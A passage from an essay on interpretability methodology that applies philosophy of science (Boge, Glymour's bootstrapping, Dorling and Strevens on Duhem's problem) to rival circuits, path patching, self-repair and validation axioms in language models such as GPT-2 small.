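The test is also easy, since the task has only four distinct inputs apart from added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. But more complex data doesn't remove the problem. When they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

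They considered choosing the simplest explanation, but simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They also discuss accepting several explanations, as long as each helps to predict or control the network. This may be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular head copies names, because two useful explanations can imply different answers.

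### Rival circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so the number of possible subsets has more than 9,700 digits, and nobody can check every circuit. A circuit's output depends on the sum of what its components add to the residual stream. With so many subsets, some that share few connections will produce nearly the same sum. If the model scores its answer well above the alternatives, a small difference in the sum won't change the answer.

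The proof shows that faithful rivals exist, but not that they plausibly describe how the model works. A subset that reaches the right sum by coincidence may fail on other prompts, and its parts may have no describable roles. Finding a circuit by studying what its heads do gives a researcher some protection against such coincidences, but an automated search that tries a great many subsets and keeps the most faithful gives much less.

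*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applies the exhaustive approach to pre-trained language models by limiting its scope. It tests every subset of a specific group of neurons that a researcher might report as responsible for an answer, rather than searching the whole network. It uses models from three families and questions in ordinary language. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. So model size alone doesn't determine the number of alternatives, and researchers have less reason to worry about them on prompts the model answers confidently.

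Two circuits that appear to be rivals are sometimes both real. The literature review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits write the answer at the same time while the model reasons step by step. If each of two circuits can do the task and the model runs both, the claims about what their components do may all be true. The exclusion claims may also be true, because the model can do the task without either circuit as long as it has the other. But it would be wrong to conclude that the other circuit is idle. The completeness test checks for this kind of redundancy.

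### The cost of ruling out rivals

One example is enough to show that some small circuit is sufficient for a task, but showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller one. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder the second kind of claim is to establish.

They took pairs of IOI prompts that differ in which name is repeated, and so in the right answer. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with those from the other prompt. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. All other heads kept running normally, so the test identifies only the heads that carry the information needed to change the answer, not all those that help compute it. It can therefore find far fewer heads than the 26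 in the IOI circuit.

In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads. He et al. also tested five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting points. In each of these, two heads were enough, and exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs passed. The smallest sufficient set can therefore be unique in a real language model, although larger sets may also pass, if only because they contain the successful pair.

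They then tested seven larger models on up to three tasks, using a statistical procedure designed to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time. Showing that some set of a given size was sufficient took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, depending mainly on how far the set's success rate was above the threshold. Ruling out every individual head took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out every pair of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000, because the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs.

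That is only about two interventions per pair. Most pairs are easy to exclude, because a pair that succeeded 90% of the time would have only a 1% chance of failing twice in a row. The number of interventions becomes large because the number of sets grows very quickly with their size. A model with 56,280 pairs of heads has over 6 million sets of three. A researcher would have to exclude more than 10²⁷ sets of heads to show in this way that no circuit smaller than the IOI circuit would succeed. Even then, the researcher would not have excluded alternatives with 26 or more heads.

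A search for one sufficient set can also produce false claims, because researchers usually estimate the success rates of many sets on the same batch of prompts and report a set that passes. The set that scores best often does so by chance. A study by He and colleagues found that with 100 prompts, this method accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it accepted 16%. Their own procedure accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts on the language models.

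### What a rival does to belief in a part

Boge thinks that if a rival passes every test that H has passed, some of H's parts don't share in its success. He adds a third condition to Schurz's two, under which a part gains no confirmation from H's success if the evidence confirms a rival at least as strongly and the rival lacks that part. For example, he thinks we would now say that Joseph Priestley's experiments on burning supported oxygen at least as well as phlogiston, so the success of the phlogiston theory was no reason to believe in phlogiston.

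An illustration with invented numbers shows what this condition gets right. H and a rival, R, each have a credence of 0.3. Both include C1, the claim that head 9.9 belongs to the circuit. Only H includes C2, the claim that head 9.0 belongs to it. If neither H nor R is true, C1 and C2 are both false. E is a good faithfulness score, with probability 0.9 if either H or R is true and 0.3 otherwise. After one pass,

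$$P(C_1 \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 0.82, \qquad P(C_2 \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The next table continues with further passes, which are independent once we know whether H, R or neither is true.

| Passes in a row | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
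| 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.997 | just under 0.50 |

C2 becomes more probable, even though the evidence supports R exactly as much as it supports H. So if any rise in probability counts as confirmation, Boge's condition is false. But Boge doesn't count every rise as confirmation, so he can accept these numbers and still deny that the test confirmed C2.

His denial has a point. The test raised C2 only by making it less likely that H and R are both false. It did nothing to favour H over R, and so nothing to show whether head 9.0 belongs to the circuit, given that one of them is right. This is why C2 can't rise above 0.5, however many tests of this kind the circuit passes. In general, the limit is

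$$\frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(R)}$$

with both probabilities taken before the tests. The limit depends on how plausible the rival was to begin with. If R had started at 0.01 instead of 0.3, C2 could have risen to 0.97. A far-fetched rival that would pass the same tests is therefore no great threat to belief in a part.

The result of applying Boge's condition to such a rival depends on how we measure confirmation. If R starts at a probability of 0.01, one pass raises the probability of H by 0.26 and that of R by less than 0.01. By the difference measure, the evidence confirms R less than H, so the condition doesn't stop C2 from being confirmed. By the ratio measure, the evidence confirms both equally, since it multiplies each probability by 1.85, so the condition does stop C2 from being confirmed. Boge acknowledges that starting probabilities complicate the comparison, but thinks the rivals in the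 historical cases he cares about were about equally plausible. Circuit researchers can't assume this, and the formula for the limit is more useful to them than a yes-or-no condition.

The naive IOI circuit is a real example of such a rival, since it passes the faithfulness test without 13 of the full circuit's heads. A researcher who finds the naive circuit plausible should remain well short of certain that those 13 heads belong in the circuit, however often she repeats the test.

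She can make a much larger mistake by not thinking of the rival at all. If she gives H a credence of 0.3 as before, but assumes that any other hypothesis would pass each test with a probability of only 0.3, her credence in H, and in C2 with it, would be 0.99 after five passes. If she had also given R a credence of 0.3, her credence in H would have been just under 0.50. Boge cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Researchers can list every rival in a tiny network, but in a language model the best they can do is leave some credence for rivals that nobody has described and assume that some of them would pass.

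The evidence supports a part much better when all the plausible rivals share it, as C1 shows. A researcher can become confident that head 9.9 belongs to the right circuit without knowing which circuit that is. This resembles selective realism, the view that we should believe only those parts of successful theories that their successors keep. Boge objects that under local holism such a part has no evidence of its own, so a selective realist has to treat its survival as a further piece of evidence. In the illustration, the probability of C1 rises by Bayes' rule without that further evidence, because both of the hypotheses that the evidence favours entail C1.

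However, if the same search method produced all the known rivals, they may share a head because the method favours it. A researcher should then expect unknown rivals to include that head less often than known ones do.

To raise C2 above its limit, she needs a result that is not equally likely under H and R. Suppose C2 is at 0.41 after one pass, and she finds a test that comes out positive with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.2 if it is not. A positive result raises C2 to 0.76, which no number of further faithfulness tests could do. New kinds of prompts may provide such a test, since *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for one version of a task often fail on another. She could also test head 9.0 directly.

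## Can the parts be tested separately?

A researcher's credence that head 9.0 belongs to the circuit can rise above its limit only if she has evidence about that claim in particular. Quine held that no such evidence exists, because claims can be tested against observation only as a group. In the classical reply, *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that scientists can use some parts of a theory to test another part.

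### Glymour's bootstrapping

As Glymour notes in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, scientists often credit or blame a fragment of a theory for a result, and not the whole of it. His procedure, called bootstrapping, is meant to explain when they may do so. Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, gives a rough version. Evidence confirms a hypothesis relative to a theory if it meets four conditions:

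1. The evidence and the hypothesis are together consistent with the theory.
2. Using statements from the theory, a scientist can compute from the evidence a value for every quantity that the hypothesis mentions.
3. These values agree with the hypothesis.
4. If the evidence had been different in some possible way, the same computation would have given values that conflict with the hypothesis.

The fourth condition rules out computations that could only have come out in the hypothesis's favour.

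Glymour's main example is Kepler's laws. The first two describe how any planet moves around the Sun. Given these laws, three well-chosen observations of Mars determine its orbit, and a fourth tests them. The third law states that the square of a planet's period, divided by the cube of its mean distance from the Sun, is the same for every planet. Observations of Mars give this ratio for Mars, but to test the law an astronomer also needs the ratio for a second planet, such as Venus. Without observing Venus, she could get its ratio only by assuming the third law, and then the two ratios would agree whatever she had observed. Data on Mars alone therefore support the first two laws but not the third, even if she believes all three.

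Christensen objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from Glymour's conditions. Kepler's laws entail an odd statement: if Mars obeys the first two laws, Venus has the same ratio as Mars, and if Mars doesn't obey them, Venus has twice the ratio of Mars. (The second half follows because, according to the theory, Mars does obey them.) With this statement, the astronomer can compute the ratio for Venus from observations of Mars alone. The result could have contradicted the third law, since Mars might have disobeyed the first two. All four conditions are therefore met without any observation of Venus.

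Glymour responded by restricting the statements that scientists may use in the computation. Christensen (1990) argues in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping* that no restriction of this kind can work, because two theories can entail the same statements and still differ in what the evidence supports. In the next table, scientists can observe the quantities A and B but not x and y.

| | First theory | Second theory |
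|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis to test | x = y | x = y |
| What A measures | A = x | A = x |
| What B measures | B = y | B = x |
| What it means if A and B agree | x and y have the same value | Two measurements of x agree |

Comparing A with B is a good test of whether x equals y in the first theory, but in the second, nobody has measured y. Yet each theory entails all the statements of the other, so a rule based only on what a theory entails must give the same result for both.

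Christensen also gives an everyday case in which someone believes that all and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life, that anyone who wears a sudra is a Zoroastrian, and that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda. He sees his neighbour praying to Ahura Mazda in a sudra. On Glymour's revised account, this observation confirms his belief about eternal life. A second observer, who thinks that all and only Zoroastrians will *fail* to have eternal life, could claim the same support for that belief.

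The 1995 paper *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* claims that a further condition, motivated by the value of varied evidence, avoids these counterexamples. Christensen himself thinks the scientist has to know which statements she believes on independent grounds and which only because they follow from the hypothesis under test. Credences can represent this difference. In the second theory, A and B are equally likely to agree whether or not x equals y, so their agreement doesn't change the probability that x equals y.

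### Using one part of a circuit to test another

Glymour applied his procedure to electronic logic circuits, in which each gate obeys an equation and an engineer wants to find a faulty gate from the circuit's inputs and outputs. According to Christensen, the procedure is equivalent to one people already use, though it also needs a second test relative to a smaller theory. Researchers who study neural networks have an easier job in one respect, since they can read and overwrite the values between the network's inputs and outputs.

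Path patching lets them use one claim about the IOI circuit to test another. Take the claim that S-inhibition head 8.6 steers the name movers away from "John". A test could go like this:

1. Pick out the name movers by their weights, which show that they copy names.
2. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and on an altered prompt in which a third name replaces the second "John".
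3. Rerun the first prompt, but give the name movers' queries the contribution that head 8.6 makes on the altered prompt. Hold the other heads at their original values when computing those queries.
4. See whether the name movers now attend more to "John".
5. Let the rest of the model run, and see whether the answer shifts towards "John" as well.

Steps 1 and 5 test the steering claim by assuming that the name movers copy what they attend to. The result can still go against the steering claim, as Glymour's fourth condition requires, because the name movers might not change where they attend.

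Christensen's objection applies here too. Suppose a researcher patches head 8.6, looks for heads whose attention shifts, and labels those heads the "name movers". She then reports that head 8.6 steers the name movers. This is like the second theory in the table, because she has measured the effects of head 8.6 twice and has not measured copying. Wang and colleagues avoided this circularity for the three main name movers because they could show from the weights that those heads copy names regardless of what head 8.6 does.

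### Removing a component and restoring it

Most component tests are simpler than this one. A researcher patches a whole component and records how much the output changes. She can do so in two directions, and each needs its own definition. Let *a* be the original prompt and *a′* the altered one. Let Y be the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, and let M be the component or set of components to patch. Then

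$$\text{loss}(M) = Y(a) - Y(a;\,M \leftarrow a'), \qquad \text{gain}(M) = Y(a';\,M \leftarrow a) - Y(a')$$

The arrow means that M takes the values it has on the other prompt, while everything else runs normally. The loss is how much performance drops when the researcher removes M's information from a working run, so it measures necessity. The gain is how much performance returns when she restores M's information to a corrupted run, so it measures sufficiency. Interpretability researchers call the first intervention noising and the second denoising.

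Both are facts about M in a particular setting, so a head can play a real role and still score zero in one of the two directions.

### Self-repair and backup heads

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation to explain a problem with patching. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Comparing what happens with and without her throw therefore makes it seem irrelevant, even though it broke the bottle.

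Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in the IOI circuit, the backup name movers took over much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that ablating a whole layer of a language model can also lead later layers to compensate, and they called this the Hydra effect. Self-repair is the general term for other components compensating for an ablated one.

Self-repair can reverse the ranking of two heads. In an example with invented numbers, a primary head adds 2 to the correct answer's logit on the original prompt, and a backup head later in the network adds 1. If the primary head's contribution disappears, the backup's rises to 2.8. On the altered prompt, neither head adds anything.

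| Heads patched on the original prompt | Y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| Backup | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Primary, while the backup runs freely | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Primary, while the backup stays at 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0.0 | 3.0 |

When the researcher patches one head at a time, the loss is 0.2 for the primary head and 1 for the backup. The backup therefore seems five times as important, although it contributes half as much in the normal run. These losses add up to 1.2, but patching both heads together produces a loss of 3. If she holds the backup at its normal value while patching the primary head, the loss for the primary head is 2. The losses for the two heads then match their contributions and add up to 3.

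Restoring the heads to the corrupted run would also have given 2 and 1 in this example, because the backup has nothing to copy in that run. But restoring misses heads that work only in combination. The minimality tests of Shi and colleagues remove connections one at a time, so they have the same weakness as the other single-component tests.

### Holding the other heads still

Vaidyanathan and colleagues build a method on the table's fourth row. They choose a set M of components to patch, and a set W of components downstream of M to hold at the values they have on the starting prompt. They call the members of W witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. In the example of the rocks, holding fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle lets Suzy's throw make a difference again. For the loss, the formula becomes

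$$\text{loss}(M;W) = Y(a) - Y(a;\,M \leftarrow a',\,W \leftarrow a)$$

Any component outside both sets runs as usual. The gain has a matching version, with the witnesses at their values on the altered prompt.

In GPT-2 small, the name movers scored 0.14 under plain patching and the backup name movers scored 0.74, so the backups looked much more important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues took witnesses into account, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

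They get figures like the second pair by averaging, because a researcher rarely knows in advance which components will compensate. In principle the average runs over many random choices of M and W:

$$\text{set effect} = \mathbb{E}_{M,W}\,[\text{loss}(M;W)]$$

When a primary head and its backup are both in M, the researcher patches them together and measures their joint effect. A backup outside M is sometimes in W, where it can't compensate. To score a single head, the researcher compares sets that contain it with sets of the same size that don't, because patching a larger set does more damage whichever heads it contains. The scores can only be used to rank heads, since even a head with no causal role isn't guaranteed a score of zero.

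Whether 0.14 or 1.16 is the better score depends on the claim being tested. From the plain score, a researcher can correctly predict that the model would do almost as well without the name movers. The score with witnesses is closer to what the name movers contribute while the model is intact, which is what the IOI hypothesis is about. But it comes from runs in which the name movers have lost their information and other heads behave as if they hadn't, a state the model never reaches by itself. To test whether the backups take over, a researcher should let them run freely, but to test whether the name movers normally do the copying, she should hold the backups fixed. In the second test she is assuming that there are backups, or at least allowing for that possibility by averaging.

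### Necessity and task specificity

Sampling enough sets to score every head is too slow for large models, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also developed a faster method, JuntaLearner. It gives each head an adjustable chance of selection, draws sets of heads, patches them, and raises the chances of heads in sets that cause large losses. The sets start large, to catch effects that appear only when several heads are patched at once, and then get smaller, to separate the heads that matter from those that were only selected alongside them. JuntaLearner then ranks the heads, and the top ones form a circuit of any chosen size.

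To evaluate such circuits, they add two measures to faithfulness. The first, which they call "kill", measures how necessary the circuit is:

$$\text{kill} = \frac{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{circuit patched}}}{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{all heads patched}}}$$

Each Y is an average over prompts. A value of 1 means patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. No witnesses are in place, so backups outside the circuit can compensate and lower the value.

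The second measure, "net", subtracts the damage that the same heads cause on other tasks:

$$\text{net} = \min(1,\text{kill}) - \text{average of } \max(0,\text{kill}_j) \text{ over the other tasks } j$$

If patching a circuit does 90% of the possible damage on IOI and an average of 30% on two other tasks (10% on one and 50% on the other), its net score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

They compared several rankings on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks that included IOI, two-digit addition and subject–verb agreement. Each figure below is an average over the fifteen model–task combinations and over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits. The last column gives the lowest net score on any combination.

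| How the heads were ranked | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Loss from patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr, which learns to keep a circuit and patch the rest | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
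| EAP-IG, which estimates effects from gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Plain patching scores within 0.01 of JuntaLearner's standard settings on all three averages, as long as the researcher ranks heads by the signed loss rather than its absolute value. The tuned version of JuntaLearner is further ahead, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same scores that the table reports, which gives it an advantage. So self-repair can badly distort a comparison between two groups of heads without spoiling a ranking of all the model's heads. JuntaLearner's clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head.

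The standard settings don't use witnesses either. Freezing all eligible downstream heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved net but lowered the other two. Starting with larger sets worked better on every model than training on single heads throughout. Freezing may have done poorly partly because kill and faithfulness are measured with the remaining heads running freely. That puts a ranking that ignores self-repair at a disadvantage, even if it better describes what each head does in the intact model.

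The net scores matter for claims about the roles of heads. On Qwen3, EAP-IG found circuits that were about as necessary as the best ones on four of the five tasks, yet its net score was negative on three. The same heads kept coming up on different tasks. If a head is necessary for IOI because it does something that almost every task needs, the large loss from removing it is poor evidence that it inhibits or moves names. But a low net score doesn't refute such a role, because removing a head that copies names in any context would also damage other tasks that involve copying, and "name mover" would still describe it well.

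Comparing MAttr with JuntaLearner also shows that the two kinds of test favour different circuits. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did better on kill in twelve of the fifteen combinations, and MAttr did better on faithfulness in eight. Each method did well on the measure closest to its training. Backups can make a circuit sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary, so a claim that some heads are "responsible" for the behaviour may mean that they are sufficient for it or that they are necessary.

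### Testing each step and the steps together

Losses and gains show that a component matters, but like faithfulness scores they don't depend on the label a researcher gives it. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose tests that do. They divide a network into a sequence of steps and write the hypothesis as a program with the same number of steps. For each step, the researcher supplies a translation from activations into the program's symbols and another from the symbols back into activations. Four requirements, which they call axioms, then compare the program with the network:

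| | Compare the internal state after the step | Compare the network's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the program, starting from the network's own state | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All the program's steps so far, starting from the input | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

To test component equivalence, the researcher translates the network's real state before a step into the program's terms, runs that step of the program on it, and compares the result with the network's state afterwards. To test component replaceability, she translates the program's result back into activations, inserts it into the network, and checks whether the final answer stays the same. These two axioms test the components, while the prefix axioms test how they work together, because each step of the program has to use whatever the earlier steps produced. The less often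 the comparison fails on random inputs, the better the hypothesis satisfies the axiom.

Passing the component tests doesn't guarantee passing the prefix tests, since small errors can accumulate. If each step gives the wrong internal state on at most 2% of inputs, ten steps together could be wrong on as many as 20%, and fifty steps could be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues could derive even such a weak limit for the final answer only under strong additional assumptions. They point out that a well-known analysis of a network that does modular addition gave evidence similar to what their two component axioms require, but none for the composition of its steps.

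Their main case study is a two-layer transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₃", and up to five variables. The network has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer parses the formula into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check whether particular assignments satisfy it, and the rest of the network answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active enough. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can check them all.

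The neurons have two descriptions. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. In the more detailed one, a small decision tree predicts when a neuron is active, and some assignments can make the neuron less active. The table gives upper limits, at 95% confidence, on the error rates of the detailed description.

| Test | Parser | Neurons | Output step |
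|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | under 0.01% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix equivalence | under 0.01% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The simpler description of the neurons was wrong about their internal state on 30.9% of formulas, so it was clearly less accurate than the detailed one. But when each description replaced the real neurons, the simpler one changed the final answer on only 0.3% of formulas, and the detailed one on 1.3%. A researcher who looked only at the output would have chosen the less accurate description. The standard for the internal state is strict, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error, but it is the same for both descriptions.

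An appendix to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* tests what the prefix axioms contribute. Palumbo and colleagues damaged the parser in their program so that each clause had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one. The component tests of the two later steps didn't change, because they start from the network's own state rather than the damaged parser's output. In the prefix tests, the parser was now wrong about at least one clause in over 9% of formulas, and the error rate for the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The final step hid many of the parser's mistakes, since changing one clause often leaves a formula's answer the same. Errors therefore don't always accumulate, and researchers have to test the steps together to find out whether they do.

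Even together, the two kinds of axiom can miss a mistake if the network has duplicate components. Suppose two components in the same layer do the same job and the hypothesis describes both wrongly. If the researcher replaces one with its incorrect description, the other still supplies the right information and the answer doesn't change. According to the appendix, replacing several components at once, in every combination, could address this, but the test can't be carried out efficiently in that form.

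### What a component test assumes about the other parts

Component equivalence doesn't test the claim about the neurons in isolation, even though an error in the parser can't affect the neurons' score. To run the neurons' step of the program, the researcher first has to translate the first layer's activations into clauses. She therefore needs to know what that layer's output represents, which is part of the claim about the parser. As in bootstrapping, she uses one claim to obtain the quantity with which she tests another.

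The result can depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues got a nearly perfect score for the parser by ignoring the order of the two terms in a clause. When they required the right order, the parser failed on 84.9% of formulas. Order makes no difference to whether a clause is true and has little effect on the next layer, so these failures don't count against their hypothesis. For the neurons, they had to treat any activation above 0.5 as active but insert an activation of 2 when replacing an active neuron. Inserting 0.5 changed the final answer on about a quarter of formulas with the detailed description. In the network for modular addition, the middle step matched perfectly when they grouped all states with the same later effects, but never matched when they rounded the values to one decimal place.

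A flexible enough translation can also perform the component's computation itself. Causal scrubbing couldn't distinguish a program that compares 1/x with 1/y from a hypothesis that it compares x with y. According to the appendix, the axioms can distinguish them if the translations have to be linear. Without that restriction, the researcher could include the calculation of 1/x in the translation, and the false hypothesis would pass again.

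Palumbo and colleagues sketch how the axioms would apply to the IOI circuit but don't fully test it, because they think the hypothesis is too vague in two places. It doesn't specify how the model combines the signals from several heads that do the same job, or whether the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the repeated name, its position, or some mixture of the two. A researcher can score the circuit's faithfulness without answering either question. To test the steering claim in this stricter way, she would have to commit to an answer, which the test could then show to be wrong.

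How much she learns from a component test depends on how sure she is of the other claims it uses. Suppose her credence that head 8.6 steers the name movers is 0.5, whether or not those heads copy names. She runs the path-patching test, which succeeds if the answer shifts towards "John". If the name movers do copy names, the test succeeds with probability 0.9 when the steering claim is true and 0.1 when it is false. If they don't, it succeeds with probability 0.3 either way.

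| Credence in copying before the test | Credence in steering after a success | Credence in steering after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The same experiment is far more informative if she has already looked at the weights and is confident about the copying. This is a reason to begin with claims that can be tested while assuming little of the rest of the hypothesis, such as what a head copies or where it attends, and then use them to test claims about how heads affect each other.

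The test also changes her credence in the claim she relied on. If she was undecided about the copying, a success raises her credence in it from 0.50 to 0.63, and a failure lowers it to 0.42. After a failure, both claims are less credible, and she can't tell from the result alone which is false.

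## When a prediction fails, how should the blame be divided?

Duhem was right that a failed prediction doesn't show which claim is false, but a researcher who has credences in the claims can still work out how much to lower each one. Suppose the circuit hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumptions A together rule out a result E, and E occurs. Then at least one of H and A is false.

### Dorling's solution

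The standard Bayesian answer is the one that the philosopher Jon Dorling published in 1979 and restated in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). If H is true, E can only have occurred because A failed. If H is false, E could have occurred with A true or with A false. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If H and A are independent, Bayes' rule gives

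$$\text{odds}(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H \wedge \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}{P(E \mid \neg H \wedge A)\,P(A) + P(E \mid \neg H \wedge \neg A)\,P(\neg A)} \times \text{odds}(H)$$

Dorling simplifies this by assuming that once A has failed, E is equally probable whether or not H is true. Let r compare how probable E is when only H is false with how probable it is when A is false:

$$r = \frac{P(E \mid \neg H \wedge A)}{P(E \mid \neg A)}$$

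Then

$$\text{odds}(H \mid E) = \frac{\text{odds}(H)}{1 + r \cdot \text{odds}(A)}, \qquad \text{odds}(A \mid E) = r \cdot P(\neg H) \cdot \text{odds}(A)$$

If r is small, the rivals of H would rarely produce this result when A is true, so most of the blame falls on A.

Dorling's main case is the motion of the Moon, which over the centuries appeared to be speeding up. Laplace derived the observed acceleration from Newton's theory, but Adams later found a mathematical error in the derivation. The corrected prediction no longer matched the observations, but it also depended on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences don't change the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If the Earth's rotation slows, the days get longer and the Moon appears to speed up.

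Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century had a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption. He sets r at 1/50 because he thinks such an astronomer would have given theories that predicted an acceleration of this kind only about 2% of the credence left for Newton's rivals. The failed prediction then lowers credence in Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and in the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

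Astronomers had treated the failure as a minor embarrassment. Dorling's figures make that reaction reasonable, though some philosophers saw such reactions as dogmatic. He puts the chance of matching the observed value by luck at 1 in 20. Laplace's apparent success then multiplies the odds on Newton's theory by about 30, and the later failure divides them by only 1.03.

Howson and Urbach's *Scientific Reasoning* (1989) applies a similar analysis to William Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chemists had measured the weight of chlorine as about 35.83. With the same starting values as before, credence in Prout's hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.878, and credence in the chemists' methods and the purity of their samples falls from 0.6 to 0.073. Natural chlorine later turned out to be a mixture of isotopes.

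Higher starting confidence in Newton's theory and Prout's hypothesis contributed less to their survival than Dorling himself had thought. When he reversed the starting credences in the Moon example, giving Newton's theory 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption 0.9, the theory fell only to 0.56 and the auxiliary assumption fell to 0.07. Because r is low, the failed prediction only slightly lowers credence in the theory, even for a researcher who was more confident in the auxiliary assumption.

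Dorling thinks that theories in the social sciences seldom have this protection. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but plausible rival theories predicted that they would rise, as they did. In this respect, a circuit hypothesis is more like Marx's theory than Newton's. Researchers should expect a low faithfulness score if the model needs a head that the circuit leaves out, and a great many rival circuits include such a head. So r will rarely be as low as 1/50.

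### Strevens's objection

Without Dorling's simplifying assumption, credence in H can even rise when its prediction fails. His example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the theory that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of 2, and nobody could find a disturbing influence to explain the discrepancy. Yet a result that close to the prediction would have been extremely improbable if there were no such currents. Physicists took the experiment as strong support for the theory, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of 2.

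Strevens objects that the standard posterior, P(H | E), combines the effect of the refutation with any other effect E has on H. He imagines a brilliant but controversial scientist, Newstein, who has asserted, for reasons we don't know, both that H is true and that E will occur. When E occurs, it lowers our credence in H by refuting the conjunction of H and A, but it also raises our credence in H by making Newstein seem more reliable. If the two effects are equally large, P(H | E) equals P(H), and H appears to take none of the blame.

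This could happen with a circuit. Suppose a colleague proposes a circuit and warns, without giving a reason, that it will fail under resample ablation. If it does fail, her correct warning is some evidence that she understands the model, and therefore that her circuit is right. This evidence is unrelated to how the blame should be divided between the circuit and the reference value.

To isolate the effect of the refutation, Strevens asks what the credence in a claim would be if the researcher had learned only that the conjunction is false. For H, this is

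$$P^+(H) = P(H \mid \neg(H \wedge A)) = \frac{P(H) - P(H \wedge A)}{1 - P(H \wedge A)}$$

The same formula works for A, or for any component claim, with that claim in place of H in the first term of the numerator. It becomes simpler in terms of doubt. If X is any claim that the conjunction entails, then

$$\frac{P^+(\neg X)}{P(\neg X)} = \frac{1}{P(\neg(H \wedge A))}$$

A refutation multiplies the doubt about every claim by the same number, just as a success reduces every doubt by the same proportion. A claim that was nearly certain remains fairly certain, because there was little doubt to multiply.

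When a hypothesis is long, the blame on each part can be tiny. In the IOI illustration, the researcher gave H a credence of 0.2 and each of its 59 claims about 0.973. If she also gives A a credence of 0.7, independently of H, the probability that H and A are both true is 0.14. A refutation then multiplies her probability that H is false, and that each claim is false, by 1.16. H falls to 0.07, but each of the 59 claims falls only to 0.969. She already thought that something in H was probably wrong, and the refutation doesn't help her find it.

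### A failed circuit test, worked both ways

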